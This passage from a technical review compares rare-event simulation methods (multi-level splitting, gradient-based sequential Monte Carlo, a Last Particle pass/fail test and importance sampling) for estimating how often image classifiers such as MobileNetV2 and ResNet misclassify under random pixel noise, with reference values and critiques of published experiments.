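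A modified version drops the bound and is easier to transfer to images. It uses the learned set only to choose the centres, then runs the real system on every draw and counts true failures. In the two-dimensional test, this version was about as accurate as cross-entropy with two Gaussians, even though its training samples came from the single-Gaussian version that had missed half of p. For an image classifier too large for a mixed-integer solver, a small surrogate network could be used to choose the centres in the same way. The estimate would be unbiased, but every practical run could still miss a failure region that the surrogate lacks.

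## What has been measured on image classifiers

Bai and colleagues could check their digit experiment against ten billion crude Monte Carlo draws because p stayed above 10⁻⁷. Much smaller probabilities would require too many draws, so the reference value has to come from another method. For image classifiers, researchers have used splitting and sequential Monte Carlo, which move a population of noise vectors towards failure in stages. All the results for ImageNet photographs described below come from these methods.

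### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

Webb and colleagues use adaptive multi-level splitting, which writes p as a product of probabilities that are large enough to estimate by counting. For rising score levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0,

p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

If every factor is 0.1, a probability of 10⁻⁶ takes six stages.

1. Draw N vectors from the true noise distribution and compute their scores.
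2. Set the next level at the score that the best tenth of the vectors reach, or at 0 if that score is already positive.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of vectors at or above the level.
4. Discard the other vectors and refill the population with copies of the survivors.
5. Change each vector by T small random moves, rejecting any move that takes its score below the level. Return to step 2 until the level reaches 0.

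The copies in step 4 are identical to their originals, so only the moves in step 5 produce new samples. If there are too few moves, the population hardly advances and the next level is only slightly above the last, but the running estimate still falls tenfold. As a result, the estimate of p is too small, often by many orders of magnitude.

If the classifier never errs under the stated noise, the level never reaches 0. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the run and return zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen limit. A result of zero can mean either that errors are rarer than the limit or that the population got stuck.

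Tit and colleagues (2021) give 1,000 vectors and 1,000 moves as the typical setting for splitting. One stage then takes a million model calls, and estimating a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ takes about 16 million. Importance sampling needs far fewer calls on a flat boundary, but splitting requires neither a gradient nor a design point.

### Moves that follow the gradient

In their later paper, Tit and colleagues (2023) replaced the random moves with moves that use the gradient of s. Gradient methods need a smooth target, and a level that either accepts or rejects a vector is not smooth. They therefore define V(x) = max(0, −s(x)), which is zero when the classifier errs, and give each noise vector a density proportional to

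φ(x) exp(−bV(x)).

At b = 0, this is the true noise distribution. As b grows, correctly classified noise vectors lose weight, until only those that cause misclassification remain. For example, a noisy image with a score of −2.5 keeps 8% of its density at b = 1 and 0.005% at b = 4.

Each time the method raises b from b_k to b_{k+1}, it averages exp(−(b_{k+1} − b_k)V) over the population. The product of these averages estimates p, and Tit and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased. They choose each new b to keep the effective sample size at a fixed share of the population. They set this share to 85% in the network experiments and recommend tuning it for each architecture.

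They tried two gradient methods for the moves. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives each vector a random velocity and simulates a short path along which the gradient steers the motion towards an error. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) is the special case with a single step per path. Both methods then accept or reject the move, which keeps the distribution correct. As a control, they used random-walk moves, which replace x by (x + rG)/√(1 + r²), where G is a fresh standard Gaussian vector and r sets the size of the move. The rest of the algorithm is the same, so any difference in results comes from the gradient.

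The first test was the half-space example, with p = 10⁻⁶ and p = 10⁻¹² and 200 runs at each setting. The runs took roughly 10⁴ to a few times 10⁵ calls. The gradient methods were more accurate than both splitting and the random walk. At p = 10⁻⁶ the difference vanished as the number of calls grew, but at p = 10⁻¹² it persisted.

On the same problem, importance sampling from the exact design point needs only 540 to 810 calls for 10% precision, and line sampling needs one line. But the boundary in this problem is flat, which is the ideal case for any method that starts from a design point.

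### Four reference values

Tit and colleagues then estimated p for three networks with uniform noise on [−ε, ε] added to every pixel. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their reference values, using a rate of 10,000 images a second.

| Network and data | ε | Reference p | Crude Monte Carlo draws for 10% precision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 200 units, MNIST | 0.15 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 million years |
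| Two layers of 200 units, MNIST | 0.18 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.9 × 10⁸ | 16 hours |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 0.13 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.1 × 10¹² | 10 years |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.1 × 10⁹ | 11 days |

The reference value for MNIST at ε = 0.15 comes from the Hamiltonian method itself, run 200 times with 4,096 vectors and 200 moves per stage. Every move needs at least one gradient, so these runs took at least 330 million calls for each value of b. The reference run at ε = 0.18 was smaller, with 1,024 vectors and 50 moves.

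The reference values come from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, one of the methods being compared, so if it systematically missed a failure region, the reference values would miss it too. The best evidence against this is that the other methods approach the same values when they get enough moves. Splitting is a particularly useful check because it uses no gradients and draws the uniform noise directly instead of mapping it from standard normal space. Crude Monte Carlo could independently check the value at ε = 0.18 in less than a day.

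### One digit at two noise levels

At ε = 0.15, splitting needed at least 500 moves per stage before its average came close to the reference value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. The Hamiltonian method needed 10, and its estimates varied much less over 100 runs. With fewer moves, splitting gave estimates so low that the plot's scale extends to 10⁻³². The random walk also gave low estimates with few moves. At ε = 0.18 its average was closer to the reference, but its estimates still varied more than those of the gradient methods. MALA was slightly more efficient than the full Hamiltonian method with five moves per stage. Tit and colleagues suspect this is because their automatic choice of path length is far from optimal.

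The plots exaggerate the underestimation because they average the logarithm of the estimates. An unbiased estimate that varies a lot has an average logarithm below log p. If the estimates are lognormal and typically vary by a factor of 10, their mean can equal p while their average logarithm is log(p/14). This could explain an apparent error of one or two orders of magnitude, but it could hardly explain sixteen.

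The two MNIST values also give a rough check on whether the boundary is flat. Tit and colleagues describe a single test image, so the values presumably belong to the same digit. In that case, increasing the noise by 20% raised p by a factor of 600 million. If the boundary were flat and the noise Gaussian, a probability of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ would mean β = 8.10. The stronger noise would reduce β to 6.75 and raise p only to about 7 × 10⁻¹².

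Uniform noise alone doesn't explain the gap. A weighted sum of many uniform variables is nearly Gaussian, so a linear classifier that relies on hundreds of pixels would behave almost like the flat case. Either the boundary is considerably curved, or a few dozen pixels determine the label and the noise has to push most of them close to their limits. In both cases, scaling β with the noise level, as suggested earlier for Gaussian noise, would be badly misleading for this digit.

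### Two ImageNet photographs

For ImageNet, Tit and colleagues tested MobileNetV2 (53 layers, about 3.4 million parameters) and ResNet18 (18 layers, about 11 million parameters), both of which they call rather lightweight. They used one photograph per network and 50 runs per setting, with populations of 64 to 512 vectors. The runs took between about 10⁴ and 4 × 10⁵ calls.

The gradient methods used 10 moves per stage. With the same number of moves, the random walk clearly underestimated p for MobileNetV2. For ResNet18, its bias was smaller, but its estimates varied more than those from the gradient methods.

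Splitting did worse. For MobileNetV2 with 64 vectors and 20 moves, the average logarithm of its estimates was minus infinity, which happens if even one of the 50 runs returns zero. For ResNet18 it returned zero even with large populations and many moves, which is surprising because ResNet18 has the larger failure probability. The moves may have been too large. The noise range for ResNet18 is thirteen times narrower, so moves that suit the MobileNetV2 experiment would usually land outside it, and the sampler would reject them.

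The two values can't be used to compare the networks because both the photograph and the noise level differ. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of at most 0.01 is barely visible, so the ResNet18 photograph must lie unusually close to a class boundary to have a failure probability as high as 10⁻⁸.

### A pass-or-fail test

Many users only need to know whether p is below some critical value p_c. For this purpose, Tit and colleagues (2021) adapted the Last Particle algorithm, a form of splitting that replaces one vector at a time. It removes the vector with the lowest score, copies one of the others and moves the copy t times while keeping its score above that of the removed vector. If the lowest score is still negative after m replacements, the image passes.

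The number of replacements m follows from a theorem by Guyader and others. If every replacement is an independent draw from the noise above the current level, the number needed to bring all N vectors to failure has a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p). For p_c = 10⁻¹⁰ and a 1% risk of passing an image with p above p_c, m is 64 for N = 2 and 512 for N = 20.

Two vectors are enough for the test, but an estimate of p needs more. Each replacement multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of vectors. The number of replacements follows a Poisson distribution, so the estimate's relative second moment is p^(−1/N), which is about 30 million for N = 2 and p = 10⁻¹⁵. An estimate with 10% precision at p = 10⁻⁶ takes about 1,390 vectors and 19,000 replacements, or 380,000 calls at 20 moves per replacement. Furon compares crude Monte Carlo, which needs on the order of 1/p calls, with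 the test, which needs on the order of log(1/p_c). For an estimate with fixed relative precision, the number of calls grows as the square of that logarithm, because N must grow too.

Tit and colleagues tested 100 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per network, with two vectors, 20 moves and p_c = 10⁻¹⁵.

| Network | ε | Photographs that passed | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.02 | 71% | 1,388 |
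| MobileNet | 0.03 | 64% | 1,274 |
| MobileNet | 0.06 | 50% | 1,037 |
| ResNet50 | 0.02 | 81% | 1,537 |
| ResNet50 | 0.03 | 71% | 1,434 |
| ResNet50 | 0.06 | 59% | 1,160 |

The test is strict at the 5% risk level Furon gives for this experiment. By the theorem, a photograph with p = 10⁻¹⁸ passes only about half the time, and p must be near 10⁻²² for a photograph to pass 95% of the time. So if the moves work as intended, most of these photographs have failure probabilities far too small to matter in practice.

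That condition is doubtful. Tit and colleagues prove that replacements become independent as the number of moves grows, but they used only 20. The test uses the same random-walk moves that led to underestimates of p for MobileNetV2 in the 2023 experiments. An underestimate makes a photograph pass, so the percentages in the table may be too high.

An experiment on aircraft collision avoidance supports the same conclusion. In nine of 225 cases, the test passed a network at p_c = 10⁻⁵⁰ although a formal verifier had found a violation. Tit and colleagues attribute this to a critical probability that was too high. But these networks have only five inputs, so a failure region with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ would span about 10⁻¹⁰ of each input's range, which is finer than 32-bit arithmetic can resolve. It seems more likely that the population got stuck. Ten repeated runs gave the same decisions, but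 that does not rule this out.

On MNIST, they compared the test with DeepPoly, a fast verifier that may fail to certify a robust image. At ε = 0.015, the test passed 99% of the images and DeepPoly certified 82%. At ε = 0.1, the figures were 85% and 22%. DeepPoly has to rule out errors for every perturbation in the range, while the test ignores errors rarer than 10⁻³⁵, so the gap doesn't mean that DeepPoly is wrong about the images it didn't certify.

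In the ImageNet runs, the 1,537 sequential calls for ResNet50 took 34 seconds on a data-centre GPU, or about 45 calls a second. Importance sampling would finish the same number of calls much sooner because it can run its draws in large batches.

Furon concludes from these results that deep classifiers are extremely robust to random noise, but asks whether this matters when ImageNet networks mislabel about 20% of clean images. It hardly matters for overall accuracy. Local failure probabilities are more useful when a network has to classify a particular input reliably, such as a stop sign photographed by a camera whose noise is known.

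### Importance sampling guided by attacks

Tit and Furon tested attack-driven importance sampling on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and reported accurate estimates for a variety of models. CIFAR-10 is a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, about four times as many as an MNIST digit.

This result weakens Webb and colleagues' objection that importance sampling scales poorly with dimension. The objection still holds for proposals learned from samples. In 3,072 dimensions, fitting just the centre of such a proposal would take about 3,900 equally weighted failing draws to keep the loss near a factor of two, whereas an attack needs only a few dozen gradients.

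The error of FORM, one of the methods in the comparison, does not necessarily grow much with image size. In the earlier example of a linear classifier under uniform noise, FORM is off by a factor of 280 at 784 pixels and about 290 at 3,072 pixels or more.

Tit's thesis, *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation*, defended in Rennes in April 2024, presents a new algorithm that makes importance sampling easier to apply to differentiable classifiers. Thales, where Tit worked during his earlier studies, released the software in June. Its instructions show importance sampling with 1,000 draws and an experiment with 10 repetitions. For a flat boundary at p = 10⁻⁶ and an exact design point, 1,000 draws would give a coefficient of variation of about 7%. Ten repetitions can reveal a much larger spread, but they determine the standard deviation only to within about 25%.

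### Why ImageNet remains difficult

Some methods can produce estimates for large images. The gradient-based population methods did so for two ImageNet networks a year before Tit and Furon reported that their own method could not handle such images.

The attack is probably not the obstacle. Furon's slides show results on ResNet50 for Boundary Projection, an attack partly inspired by HLRF that performs best within about 50 iterations. Attacks of this kind routinely find short perturbations of ImageNet photographs, but a short perturbation in pixel space need not be close to the design point for uniform noise.

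The uniform noise map is not a sufficient explanation either. In the equally weighted linear classifier, the damage from the bent boundary levels off as the number of pixels grows. For large images, it has the same effect on the weights as a flat boundary whose direction is wrong by about 12 degrees. The 3,200 draws that were enough for 784 pixels would therefore also be enough for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

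That leaves the network's own boundary. It could be more strongly curved than in this linear example, or, with a thousand classes, it could enclose many failure regions at similar distances. The population methods partly avoid both problems because they don't rely on a single point, but they can still miss a region if none of their vectors reaches it.

### Comparisons at equal numbers of calls

In these studies, importance sampling and the population methods can be compared fairly only on the half-space problem, because the network experiments differ in too many ways. Tit and colleagues (2023) used uniform noise on a digit classifier with two layers of 200 units. The dominating-point method, which Bai, Huang and colleagues developed for neural networks and random forests, was applied with Gaussian noise to a digit classifier with layers of 20 units.

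Reported savings over crude Monte Carlo depend on how rare the errors are, so they are not enough on their own to judge a method. For example, *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) reports a 43-fold reduction in sample size for tests of autonomous vehicles. Importance sampling with an exact design point on a flat boundary reduces the sample size by a factor of almost 300 at an error probability of 10⁻³, and by a factor of 185,000 at 10⁻⁶.

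A rough break-even point can still be estimated. The population methods used on the order of 10⁵ calls per network. With that many draws, importance sampling reaches 10% precision if its relative second moment is below about 1,000. For a flat boundary at p = 10⁻⁶ with the centre on the boundary, the largest direction error that meets this limit is between 20 and 30 degrees. If an attack finds the direction more accurately than that, importance sampling would need fewer calls than the population methods, provided that there is only one important failure region.

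None of the network measurements in this section used line sampling. The abstracts of Tit and Furon's paper and of Tit's thesis do not mention it, and the Thales package lists only crude Monte Carlo, FORM and importance sampling. The nearest experiment is the 2015 gradient-line study on MNIST described earlier, which did not estimate p for a single image. The call counts given earlier for line sampling on classifiers are therefore predictions based on formulas and structural problems. Testing them would take little computation. At 11 calls per line, 1,000 lines on the 200-unit digit classifier take 11,000 calls, and the result could be compared with the existing reference value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷.
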